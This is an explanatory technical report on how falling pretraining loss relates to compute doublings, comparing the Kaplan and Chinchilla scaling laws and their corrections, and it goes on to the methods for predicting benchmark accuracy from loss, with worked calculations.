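# How falling pretraining loss translates into AI capability per doubling of compute

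## What pretraining loss, compute and benchmark scores measure

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Pretraining loss is the standard measure of how well it predicts, and worse predictions mean a higher loss. Each doubling of the computation used in training lowers the loss by a small and roughly predictable amount. Forecasters of AI progress have relied heavily on this pattern since the early 2020s. But most people want to know whether a future model will pass an examination, repair a program or carry out a week of research unaided. Lower loss generally goes with more ability of this sort, but it is uncertain how much ability a given drop in loss brings.

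That exchange rate now matters for policy as well as forecasting. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's loss figures in November 2026 and proposed the measure as a basis for shared safety standards. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied in December with Anthropic's own figures and reservations about basing limits on them.

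### Tokens, base models and post-training

Before a language model processes text, a separate program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are units from a fixed list called the vocabulary. A common word is usually a single token, and a rare one may take several. Vocabularies range from a few hundred entries to more than a million in experiments. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns each vocabulary entry a probability of being the next token.

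Pretraining repeats this prediction across a very large body of text. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes how the model starts with random parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), predicts each token from those before it, and is penalized according to how little probability it gave the token that came next. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make the true text more probable. The result is a base model, which can continue any text but has not been trained to follow instructions.

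Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. It includes fine-tuning on examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that led to success. Kaplan credits reinforcement learning with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful, honest and harmless assistants, among other things. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the machine learning educator Raschka (2026) suggests that, roughly, pretraining supplies knowledge, post-training gives the model access to it, and the surrounding software lets the model apply it.

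Pretraining loss measures only the base model, so two products built on the same base model have the same loss even though their capabilities can differ greatly. For this reason, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks the measure misses "at least half the picture".

### Loss and perplexity

To compute the loss, researchers take text that they kept out of training, run the model over it, and record the probability it gave to each token that really occurred. They take the natural logarithm of each probability, reverse the sign, and average the results. For a text of T tokens, in which p₁ to p_T are the probabilities of the actual tokens:

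loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T) / T

With natural logarithms, loss is measured in nats per token. Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The negative logarithms of these probabilities are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22 nats, and the loss is their mean, 0.77. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here e^0.77, or about 2.15. A model choosing among 2.15 equally likely tokens at every step would have the same loss. Log-perplexity, the term on OpenAI's published chart, is another name for the loss. Zero loss would require a probability of 1 for every token, which a model can't achieve on ordinary text because the text is partly unpredictable.

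Because the loss is logarithmic, halving a token's probability always adds 0.69 nats, whether the probability falls from 0.5 to 0.25 or from 0.002 to 0.001. Small improvements compound over a passage. For example, a drop of 0.01 nats per token raises the typical probability of each token by only about 1%, but it raises the probability of a thousand-token passage by a factor of e¹⁰, or roughly 22,000. The average loss does not show whether such a gain comes from better arithmetic or from better guesses about punctuation. Raschka similarly notes that log-perplexity measures next-token prediction, not success at tasks, although he finds its correlation with perceived real-world performance striking.

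Loss can also be read as a measure of compression. With logarithms to base 2, the penalty for a token is the number of bits that an ideal code based on the model's predictions would need to store it. Greene notes that on long sequences, practical coding methods come within a couple of bits of the ideal total. A model that predicts text better can therefore compress it further. Pachocki uses the words prediction and compression interchangeably, and regards most other techniques in AI as ways of harnessing the intelligence that this process produces.

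### Different tokenizers and different texts

The loss is an average per token, so it depends on how many tokens the text is split into. In the example above, the model gave the text a probability of 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.1. Suppose a second tokenizer splits the same text into two tokens instead of three, and a model using it also gives the text a probability of 0.1. The two models have predicted the text equally well, and each has a total loss of 2.30 nats. But the second model has an average loss of 1.15 nats per token and a perplexity of 3.16, compared with 0.77 and 2.15 for the first.

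Researchers get round this by dividing by something that belongs to the text, usually its length in bytes, the units in which computers store characters. Choe, Al-Rfou and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging the Gap for Tokenizer-Free Language Models*, gave the justification: the amount of information in a text is the same however one segments it. The conversion to bits per byte is

bits per byte = (tokens ÷ bytes) × (loss in nats per token ÷ ln 2)

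If the example text is 12 bytes long, both models score 0.28 bits per byte. For a real case, *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a project that trained small models on Polish writing from before 1918, reports a loss of 2.6726 nats per token for its model of 349 million parameters. Each token covers 3.356 bytes on average, so the score is 1.149 bits per byte. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens instead of the project's 8,000, the same text would have had about a fifth fewer tokens, so a model that predicted it equally well would have had a loss of nearly 3.4 nats per token.

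*Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows that bits per byte depends on the tokenizer, although many papers describe it as independent. Untrained models spread their probability evenly over the vocabulary and have learned nothing, so in Schaeffer and Koyejo's view a fair measure would score them all the same. With V tokens in the vocabulary, an untrained model has a loss of ln V per token. A larger vocabulary raises the loss per token but reduces the number of tokens, and the two effects do not cancel. On English web text, the untrained score is best at a vocabulary of about 24,000. Two published tokenizers, each with 200,000 entries, differ by 0.88 bits per byte before any training. A tokenizer can improve the score before training because developers build vocabularies from common strings in real text, so the vocabulary already contains some information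 about the language. Schaeffer and Koyejo still accept bits per byte as a measure of how compactly a tokenizer and a model together encode a text, but they object to treating it as a measure of the model alone.

Loss depends on the text being measured, whichever unit is used. Greene compressed three texts with models from Alibaba's Qwen3 series and with gzip, an ordinary compression program. The scores below are in bits per byte, and uncompressed text scores 8.

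| Text | gzip | Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | Qwen3, 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| English news articles from 2026 | 3.03 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| A papal encyclical of May 2026 | 2.74 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| James Joyce's *Finnegans Wake* | 3.68 | 2.11 | 1.87 |

Making the model more than twenty times larger lowered its loss on the news articles by 0.20 bits per byte, but the larger model's loss was 1.27 bits per byte higher on Joyce than on the news. A loss figure is therefore close to meaningless unless the text it was measured on is specified. Loss on computer code, which is full of repeated patterns, can also differ from loss on prose.

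This limits how the companies' published figures can be used. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) explains that OpenAI measured 13 base models on the same held-out text from its own codebase, so its models can at least be compared on the same text. Anthropic used different data and units. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Kaplan cautions that only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable, not their heights. Mowshowitz also passes on a concern about comparisons within OpenAI's series, because the chart may not correct for the company's change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

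### Training compute and effective compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. For the usual kind of language model a simple rule gives a good approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more operations when the algorithm works out how to adjust the parameters.

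Regulators count training operations in much the same way. In its guidelines for general-purpose AI models, the European Commission (2025) describes two approaches, one based on a model's architecture and the other on the hardware that trained it. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reproduces examples of both. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens comes to 7.5 × 10²² operations, the same figure the rule above gives. For another model, the Commission calculated 6.5 × 10²³ operations from 370,000 hours of Nvidia H100 chip use, or about 490 trillion operations per second for each chip. Outsiders often know neither the token count nor the chip hours of a commercial model, so many published compute figures are estimates.

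The largest models use far more compute than these examples. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user backslashN relays a statement from Anthropic that most of its recent frontier models used no more than 10²⁶ operations, including post-training. That ceiling is more than a thousand times the compute in the Commission's first example, or a little over ten doublings. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a study from the evaluation organisation METR, estimated that frontier training compute had grown by a factor of at least 10,000 since GPT-2 (2019), doubling every six to ten months.

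Counting operations leaves out improvements in algorithms and data. Effective compute includes them by multiplying actual training compute by the gain they provide. If a new training technique reaches a given loss with a tenth of the operations the old one needed, 10²⁴ operations with the new technique count as 10²⁵ operations of effective compute, relative to the old technique.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated the multiplier from the published results of about 230 models on standard test texts. They found that the compute needed to predict text equally well had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 22 months. At that rate, better methods would have been worth a 22,000-fold increase in compute from 2014 to 2023. Physical compute grew about a million-fold in the same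 period, so effective compute grew about 22-billion-fold, with about 20 doublings from more computation and 14 from better methods.

Someone with access to a developer's records can count physical operations, but the algorithmic multiplier is inferred from a fitted curve. Ho and colleagues warn that they never directly observed a 22,000-fold gain, or even a 10,000-fold one, in their data. They add that some methods help only at large scale and others only at small scale, in which case no single multiplier describes the gain. Their figure also covers only progress in pretraining, not post-training.

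### Benchmark accuracy and chance level

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known correct answers, and accuracy is the share that a model gets right. MMLU, a widely used example, consists of four-option multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. Evaluators commonly put such questions to a base model in one of two ways. They can list the options under letters in the prompt and compare the probabilities the model assigns to each letter, or they can include only the question and compare the probabilities of the full text of each answer. Either way, the most probable option counts as the model's choice, and its margin over the other options does not affect the score.

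The chance level is the accuracy a model would reach by guessing, which is 25% with four options. When Schaeffer and Koyejo ran untrained models on MMLU with lettered options, every one scored 22.95%. The models gave all four letters equal probability, and the software broke ties by choosing the first option, which is correct for 22.95% of the questions. The chance level is close to zero on tasks where the model must write an answer, such as a number or a program that has to pass tests.

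Benchmark scores near chance can overstate what a model knows. The newsletter Understanding AI gives MMLU scores of 32.4% for GPT-2, 43.9% for GPT-3 and 86.4% for GPT-4. If a model knows some of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest, these scores correspond to knowing about 10%, 25% and 82% of them. About 6.5% of MMLU questions contain errors, so a model cannot legitimately score much above 93%, and AI companies have largely stopped reporting the test. A benchmark therefore measures progress only across a middle range, while the loss may keep falling before a model enters that range and after it leaves.

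### What a forecaster needs to know

Forecasts of AI progress commonly separate the growth of compute from the capability that each unit of growth brings. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many benchmark results into a single capability score, divides past gains between larger training runs and better software. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, write the separation as an equation. Their measure of capability is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability, here 50%. In words:

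growth rate of time horizon = γ × (growth rate of training compute + growth rate of algorithmic efficiency)

The sum in brackets is the growth rate of effective compute, and γ measures how strongly capability responds to it. Doubling effective compute would double the time horizon if γ were 1, but lengthen it by only 41% if γ were 0.5. Forecasters can estimate this growth rate from chip purchases, construction plans and past training runs, with more confidence about the compute than about the algorithms.

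Nobody can count γ this way. One can fit it to past models, as Whitfill and colleagues do, and assume that it will hold, or try to explain it by tracing the effects of a doubling of compute. The doubling has to lower the loss, the lower loss has to change the model's answers on particular tasks, and better scores on those tasks have to carry over to work that people need done. Each step has its own units and evidence, and an error in any of them carries into the forecast.

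## How much loss one doubling of compute removes

Researchers estimate how much loss a doubling of compute removes by training a series of smaller models, fitting a curve called a scaling law to their losses, and extending it to larger budgets. Of the two classic laws, the one from 2020 implies that one doubling at the scale of a large 2022 model lowers the loss by 3.4%, while the one from 2022 implies about 1.3%. The gap comes mainly from how each law treats irreducible loss, the part that no model can remove because text is partly unpredictable.

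### The law of 2020

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers, the network design behind most current language models, with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. (Kaplan, then working with OpenAI, is the researcher who answered Pachocki for Anthropic in 2026.) On a chart with logarithmic axes, the loss fell in a nearly straight line as compute rose. A straight line on such a chart is a power law:

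loss = (C₀ / C)^0.050

Here C is training compute and C₀ is a constant fitted to the data, 3.1 × 10⁸ petaflop-days. A petaflop-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. The formula assumes that developers choose the best model size for the available compute and have enough text to train the model. Changing the ratio of the network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 affected the loss only slightly.

Doubling C multiplies the loss by 2^−0.050, or 0.966, a drop of 3.4% at every scale. At one petaflop-day, the formula gives a loss of 2.66 nats per token, and a doubling removes 0.09 nats.

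With enough compute, this formula would take the loss to zero, which is impossible. Kaplan and colleagues pointed this out and estimated where their law would have to fail. Their recipe used most of any extra compute for larger models and little for extra text. At around 10,000 petaflop-days, a figure that could be off by a factor of ten in either direction, the predicted loss would fall below what so little text could support. The loss at that point was 1.7 nats per token, which they offered as a rough guess at the irreducible loss. In 2020 that point was still orders of magnitude away, but two years later DeepMind trained Chinchilla with about 6,800 petaflop-days.

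### The Chinchilla law

Chinchilla came out of a second, larger study. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and fitted their losses with a formula that has a floor:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the irreducible loss. The term with N is the loss added because the model is finite, and the term with D is the loss added because it is trained on a finite amount of text. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

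The formula has no compute in it, but one can derive the effect of compute from the rule that C ≈ 6ND. On a fixed budget, a developer can have 1% more parameters only by giving up about 1% of the tokens. The best split is the one where a small shift in either direction gains nothing, and that happens when

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

This balance has to hold at every budget, so N^α must grow in proportion to D^β. Together with C ≈ 6ND, that makes the best N proportional to C^(β/(α+β)) and the best D proportional to C^(α/(α+β)). Putting these back into the formula shows that both penalties shrink at the same rate:

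L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

The published values give an exponent of 0.34 × 0.28 ÷ 0.62, or 0.154. This is about three times Kaplan's 0.050, but it applies only to the reducible loss, the part above E.

The two studies also led to different advice for developers. For ten times the compute, Kaplan's team recommended a model 5.5 times larger and 1.8 times as many tokens, while Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both by a factor of about 3.2. Hoffmann's team attributed part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters and should shrink by the end of a run. Kaplan's team had used the same learning-rate schedule for every run length, which made training on less text look less effective than it could be. Most of the 2020 models were also much smaller than Hoffmann's.

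DeepMind tested the newer recipe directly by training Chinchilla with roughly the same compute as its earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, compared with Gopher's 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla predicted text better in all 19 sections of the Pile, a standard text collection, and scored 67.5% on MMLU, more than seven points above Gopher.

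### One doubling at Chinchilla's scale

The formula can take Chinchilla's size and token count as inputs. The coefficients below are published, but the results were calculated for this report and do not appear in the paper.

- Finite-model penalty: 406.4 ÷ (70 × 10⁹)^0.34 = 0.083 nats
- Finite-text penalty: 410.7 ÷ (1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 = 0.163 nats
- Loss: 1.690 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.937 nats per token, before rounding of the parts

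Doubling the compute by raising parameters and tokens by 41% each lowers the penalties to 0.074 and 0.148, and the loss to 1.912. This removes 0.024 nats per token, which is 1.3% of the total loss and 10% of the reducible loss.

These percentages also explain Kaplan's 3.4%. Under the Chinchilla law, a doubling removes about 10% of the reducible loss at any scale. At Chinchilla's scale, the reducible loss is only 13% of the total, so a doubling removes 1.3% of the total loss. At 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations, the reducible share is about a third, so a doubling removes about 3.4%. Kaplan's experiments reached that range, since a model with 1.5 billion parameters on the team's standard schedule would have used about 1.2 × 10²¹ operations. The match is approximate because the two studies used different texts and tokenizers. But a curve with a floor can look like a straight line over the range Kaplan's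 team measured, and extending that line overstates the gains at larger scales.

The published Chinchilla coefficients contain errors. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 245 of the original training runs by reading the position and colour of each dot in a chart, dropped five outliers and fitted the formula again. They found that the Chinchilla paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the finite-text penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. They also found that the fitting program had stopped too early, which one of the Chinchilla paper's lead authors later confirmed. The precision of the original estimates was a warning sign, because it would have required about 600,000 training runs and the paper used fewer than 500.

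The new fit has E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, so its compute exponent is 0.178. The table applies each set of coefficients to Chinchilla and to a training run with twice its compute. Again, only the coefficients come from the papers.

| Coefficients | Loss | Reducible loss | Removed by one doubling | Share of loss | Share of reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
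| Hoffmann and colleagues, rounded | 1.937 | 0.247 | 0.024 | 1.3% | 9.9% |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 1.921 | 0.227 | 0.023 | 1.2% | 10.0% |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.974 | 0.157 | 0.018 | 0.9% | 11.6% |

Under the corrected fit, each doubling of compute removes a quarter less loss than under the original, rounded fit. The corrected fit is probably the better guide. At Chinchilla's proportions, its two penalties are close to the balance that optimal training requires. It also implies an optimum of about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio DeepMind used, while the original fit implies about 70.

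Each further doubling removes fewer nats than the last, because it removes about a tenth of the reducible loss that remains. With the rounded coefficients, ten doublings beyond Chinchilla, or about 1,000 times the compute, would remove a total of 0.16 nats.

### Are such returns poor?

In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord accepts that scaling has produced impressive systems but argues that the laws behind it are evidence of a very inefficient process. Under Kaplan's exponent, halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.050), or 2²⁰, times the compute, which is about a million. In Kaplan's own chart, the loss likewise falls from 6 to 3 as compute rises a millionfold. If accuracy is defined as one divided by the loss, the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists seldom call a problem tractable when the compute it requires grows that steeply.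 Ord adds that the Chinchilla results are worse still, because the curve bends away from a straight line and each further improvement takes more compute than a power law would predict.

The arithmetic is right, but its meaning depends on which loss is being halved. Half of Chinchilla's total loss would be 0.97 nats, far below either estimate of the irreducible loss, so under the Chinchilla law no amount of compute could reach it. This is the bend that Ord describes. It reflects the unpredictability of the text as well as the inefficiency of the method, and even a perfect predictor could not get below the irreducible loss. Ord told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that halving "the amount of this error that's remaining" takes a million times the compute. If the remaining error means the reducible loss, the Chinchilla exponents imply that halving it takes only about 90 times the compute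 with the published coefficients and about 50 times with the corrected ones.

Kaplan and colleagues suggested in 2020 that the reducible loss, the distance above the floor, would be a more meaningful measure than the loss itself, and that even a small decrease in it might bring a significant gain in quality. Ord's figures fit this reading fairly well. His essay puts the steps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4 at about 70 times the compute each, and calls each a perceptible leap. If those models had all followed the Chinchilla recipe, each step would have roughly halved the reducible loss. Every further halving would take about the same multiple of compute again, which is large but far less than a millionfold.

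Defenders of scaling can also point out that 0.024 nats looks small only because it is an average per token, and that it adds up to 24 nats over a passage of 1,000 tokens. But any difference in loss becomes large over a long enough text, so the 24 nats should be compared with the model's total reducible loss on the passage, which falls from about 247 nats to 222 after the doubling.

*Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* offers a more concrete measure, based on an ideal judge who reads a text token by token and compares its probability under a human writer and under the model. The judge decides once one probability is ten times the other. Suppose the text is human-written and the fitted E is its true unpredictability. The evidence then builds up, on average, at a rate equal to the reducible loss. With the published coefficients, the judge would need about 9 tokens to rule out a model like Chinchilla,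 and about 10 after a doubling of compute. With the corrected coefficients, it would need about 15 and 17. A doubling therefore increases the number of tokens the judge needs by 11% to 13%, a modest gain that is hard to see from the figure of 24 nats.

Another reply is that the gain falls mostly on rare and difficult tokens, where it matters most. If only one token in 50 improved, for example, an average drop of 0.024 nats would mean a drop of 1.2 nats on each of those tokens, more than tripling its probability. Some evidence suggests that improvement is uneven. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* examines checkpoints from OPT models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. At a given perplexity, a similar subset of tokens had the largest reductions in loss, regardless of model size. Losses on other tokens stayed flat, or rose before falling again.

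That supports the claim that the improvement is concentrated in some tokens, but not the claim that those tokens are rare or that useful work depends on them. The argument that they are rare is mostly theoretical. *Whence the Fractals in our Stars* (2026) argues that scaling laws arise because natural data contains ever rarer features, which larger models gradually pick up. If so, later doublings would teach a model progressively less common things. Some of these would be valuable and some trivial, and the average loss weights them by how often they occur and how badly the model predicted them. How useful a reduction of 0.024 nats is therefore depends on how accuracy on real tasks changes with the loss, which neither scaling law describes.

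Ord also doesn't conclude that scaling was a mistake. He allows that companies had a lot of room to raise spending, and that the financial value of better models might grow much faster than their technical scores. On this view, the scaling laws show poor but predictable returns, and a company can rationally pay for them if the financial gain is large enough.

### How well anyone can measure the law

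The loss removed by one doubling of compute is close to the smallest difference that comparing two training runs can detect. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that their losses varied by about 0.02 nats depending on the random seed, which sets the arbitrary starting point of a run. Two models trained a doubling of compute apart could therefore have almost the same loss by chance. The scaling law becomes visible only over many runs and a wide range of compute.

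Estimating a scaling law accurately also takes careful tuning. Before training, a developer must choose hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that training does not adjust. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested how much these choices affect a scaling law. The researchers fitted laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and checked the predictions on models with up to 268 million. When they tried 4 hyperparameter settings at each scale, they could see no law. With 16, they still could not estimate one reliably. With 64, the law was clear but extrapolated weakly, and with 256 it was accurate.

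Small models need this much searching because good settings are rarer for them. In the same experiments, the share of settings that came within 0.1 bits per character of the best possible loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. If a researcher does the same light tuning at every size, the smallest models will tend to fall furthest short of their best, and the fitted slope will be wrong. But searching at small sizes takes little compute. One run at a billion parameters uses about as much as 65,536 runs at 4 million, if the amount of training text grows in proportion to model size.

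The method of counting parameters mattered less. Researchers have long argued over whether to include the parameters that represent the vocabulary, and some blamed that choice for part of the disagreement between the 2020 and 2022 laws. Lourie and colleagues found that every way of counting gave a reasonable law once they had tuned the models well.

The irreducible loss, E, is much harder to estimate than the slope near the data. As *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) explains, a model's measured loss gives only an upper limit on how unpredictable the text is, so E has to be estimated by extending the fitted curve. When Lourie and colleagues fitted the law repeatedly to separate samples of 128 runs per scale, the curves agreed closely around the models they had trained, but the estimates of E varied widely.

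Whether two designs are assumed to share the same irreducible loss can affect which one looks better at large scale. The same researchers compared two positions for a transformer's normalization layers, which keep signals inside the network at a steady scale. The design that did worse in their experiments would eventually overtake the other at larger scales if each had its own irreducible loss, but never if they shared one value. The researchers could not tell which was the case without runs at those scales.

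A formula can also fit the data closely and still extrapolate poorly. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula that combines features of the Kaplan and Chinchilla laws. On one set of training runs, the Chinchilla formula explained 99.5% of the variation in loss and the new one 99.8%, but the Chinchilla formula's errors were about three times as large as the new one's in extrapolating to bigger models. Hoffmann and colleagues had also noticed that their results curved slightly, so the trend in the smallest third of their compute budgets differed from the trend in the largest third. The range of 0.018 to 0.024 nats is therefore a fair estimate for models trained like Chinchilla, but a less reliable one for models trained with a hundred or a thousand times the compute.

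### Better algorithms as extra compute

Training methods changed between Gopher and Chinchilla, and they have changed again since. The published formula gives Gopher a loss of 1.993 nats and Chinchilla 1.937. Gopher could have matched Chinchilla's loss almost exactly at its original ratio of parameters to tokens, but it would have needed twice as many of each, which takes 3.4 times Chinchilla's compute. DeepMind achieved the lower loss with no change in hardware, by dividing its compute better between parameters and tokens. Effective compute counts this improvement as a 3.4-fold increase in the compute budget.

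Ho and colleagues built the idea into the Chinchilla formula by replacing N and D with effective parameters and effective data, which grow exponentially with the year of publication even if the real numbers stay fixed. In the formula, a model from a later year is therefore equivalent to a larger one trained on more text. The two growth rates add up to the growth rate of effective compute from better methods. Their estimate that required compute halves every eight months combines many versions of this formula. Their preferred version gave a halving time of 6.1 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 3.3 to 11.3 months.

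If better methods halve the compute needed to reach a given loss every eight months, a year of progress is worth 1.5 doublings of compute. With Chinchilla as the starting point and its published coefficients, that would remove about 0.036 nats of loss. The wider interval for the halving time, 2 to 22 months, gives a range of 0.12 to 0.014 nats. These estimates are again calculated from published figures, and they are rough because most of the models that Ho and colleagues fitted left out the irreducible loss, which their data could not determine.

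Effective compute also relies on the assumption that better methods act like a larger compute budget and leave the scaling exponent unchanged. Ord makes the same assumption when arguing that algorithmic progress does not overcome the diminishing returns of scaling. If methods cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year, the next improvement takes less compute, but the compute needed for further improvements still rises just as steeply. However, Ho and colleagues also tried versions of their model in which the exponents could vary, including some in which they changed over time, and these predicted held-out results nearly as well as the preferred version. Results published up to 2023 therefore do not rule out that some new methods made the curve steeper, in which case their value would keep growing with scale.

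Losses alone also don't show how much of an improvement came from better methods and how much from more hardware. Cotra and Denain calculated that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Either a faster build-up of compute or a series of better methods could have caused this acceleration.

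## Predicting benchmark scores from loss

Developers want to predict a large model's benchmark scores before paying to train it. The usual method, which *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) calls the traditional approach, has two stages. Developers train a series of small models, then fit one curve that predicts a loss from compute and another that predicts accuracy from that loss. Extending the first curve to the planned compute budget gives a predicted loss, which the second curve converts into a predicted score. A direct forecast skips the loss and predicts accuracy from compute. Both kinds of forecast have come within about two points of the true accuracy in some tests and missed by far more in others.

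The first stage uses the scaling laws already described, usually in the Chinchilla form. Researchers disagree about which loss to predict and which curve to use to convert it to accuracy.

### From general loss to average error

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, used the loss on C4, a general collection of web text. They trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three different training sets. For each model they computed the average error on 17 benchmarks, meaning the share of answers it got wrong. Plotted against the loss, the average error followed an exponential curve:

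average error = ε − k × e^(−γL)

Here L is the loss, and ε, k and γ are constants fitted to the data. At a very high loss the last term is close to zero, so ε is the error of a model that predicts text very badly. As the loss falls, the error drops below ε, and the gap grows by the same percentage for every equal drop in loss.

Suppose γ is 1 and a model's error is 40 points below ε. Under the published coefficients, one doubling of compute at Chinchilla's scale removes about 0.024 nats of loss. That would widen the gap between the error and ε by 2.4%, or about one point. The next doubling would remove a tenth less loss and add about 0.9 points. The curve gets slightly steeper as the loss falls, but not enough to make up for the smaller drop. A larger γ would raise both gains. The value of γ depends on the benchmarks and on the text used to measure the loss.

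To test the method, Gadre and colleagues fitted the second curve to six models, the largest with 1.4 billion parameters. They used it to predict the average error of a model with 6.9 billion parameters trained on 138 billion tokens, which took about 20 times as much compute to train as the six models combined. For models trained on RedPajama, an open text collection, the prediction was off by 0.05% of the true error rate. For the web collections C4 and RefinedWeb, it was off by 0.14% and 2.94%, respectively.

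The 0.05% error was partly luck, because the error on RedPajama rose to 10.64% when the researchers left the 1.4-billion-parameter model out of the second fit. The first-stage loss curve, fitted without that model and with about a tenth of the compute, still predicted the large model's loss to within 0.7%. In this study, predicting loss was therefore easier than learning how loss translates into accuracy.

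Single benchmarks were much less predictable than the average of all 17. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the forecasts missed the error rate by 5% to 29%, depending on the training set. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a short description, they missed by 26% to 82%. Misses in opposite directions cancel in an average, so the forecast of the average can be accurate even when the forecasts for single benchmarks are not. The 17 benchmarks were also a favourable selection, because a model with 154 million parameters had scored at least ten points above chance on each of them. A later re-analysis of the 46 tasks from which they were chosen found that only a minority scaled predictably.

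### From task loss to one benchmark

To forecast a model's score on a single benchmark, researchers often replace the general loss with task loss, the model's loss on the correct answers to that benchmark's questions. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta did this for Llama 3. The company trained models with compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² operations and fitted a linear relation between training compute and the task loss of the best model at each budget. It then fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, to predict accuracy from task loss.

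To fit the sigmoid, Meta added its older Llama 2 models, which had used more compute than the small ones. This extended the curve towards the accuracy range of the planned flagship. It also meant assuming that models with the same task loss have about the same accuracy, even though the Llama 2 models were trained on different data and used a different tokenizer. Meta illustrated the method with ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions.

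Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, tested a similar method on eight benchmarks. They trained a "ladder" of 16 small models, with four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and four training lengths for each size. They used it to predict the scores of two larger models from the open OLMo 2 family, one with 7 billion parameters and about 4 trillion training tokens, the other with 13 billion and 5 trillion. The whole ladder used about 1% of the two larger models' combined compute. By the 6ND rule, the largest ladder run used about 2 × 10²¹ operations, and the two larger models used roughly 80 and 200 times as many.

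The researchers measured task loss in bits per byte, to limit the influence of the tokenizer. They fitted it with the Chinchilla formula, using parameters and tokens as separate inputs. Total compute alone would not distinguish a large model trained briefly from a small one trained for a long time. For the second stage they used this sigmoid:

accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀)))

L is now the task loss. The constant b is the accuracy of a very weak model, a is how far accuracy rises above b, and L₀ is the loss at the midpoint of the rise. The constant k sets the steepness and is negative because accuracy goes up as loss goes down. A given drop in task loss raises accuracy most near L₀ and very little at either end of the curve. The fit used about 1,400 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, plus an artificial point with zero loss and perfect accuracy to keep the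 curve from taking an unrealistic shape.

The chained forecasts missed by an average of 3.8 points for the smaller target and 4.2 for the larger. On four benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag, they came within two points for both targets. The table shows how the errors arose for the smaller target. Its figures are percentages of the true value, not points of accuracy. The middle column shows the sigmoid's error when the researchers gave it the target's true task loss.

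| Benchmark | Predicted task loss | Accuracy from true task loss | Full forecast of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.3% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| HellaSwag | 0.3% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | 11.7% | 1.0% | 4.2% |
| OpenBookQA | 1.3% | 8.2% | 10.6% |
| ARC-Challenge | 7.0% | 7.6% | 16.9% |

On ARC-Challenge, the two stages' errors added up. The first stage predicted too high a loss, which made the predicted accuracy too low. On OpenBookQA, which has only 500 questions, the loss forecast was good and the error came from the sigmoid. A bad loss forecast doesn't always lead to a bad accuracy forecast. On CommonsenseQA, the loss forecast was off by almost 12%, but the accuracy forecast was off by only 4%.

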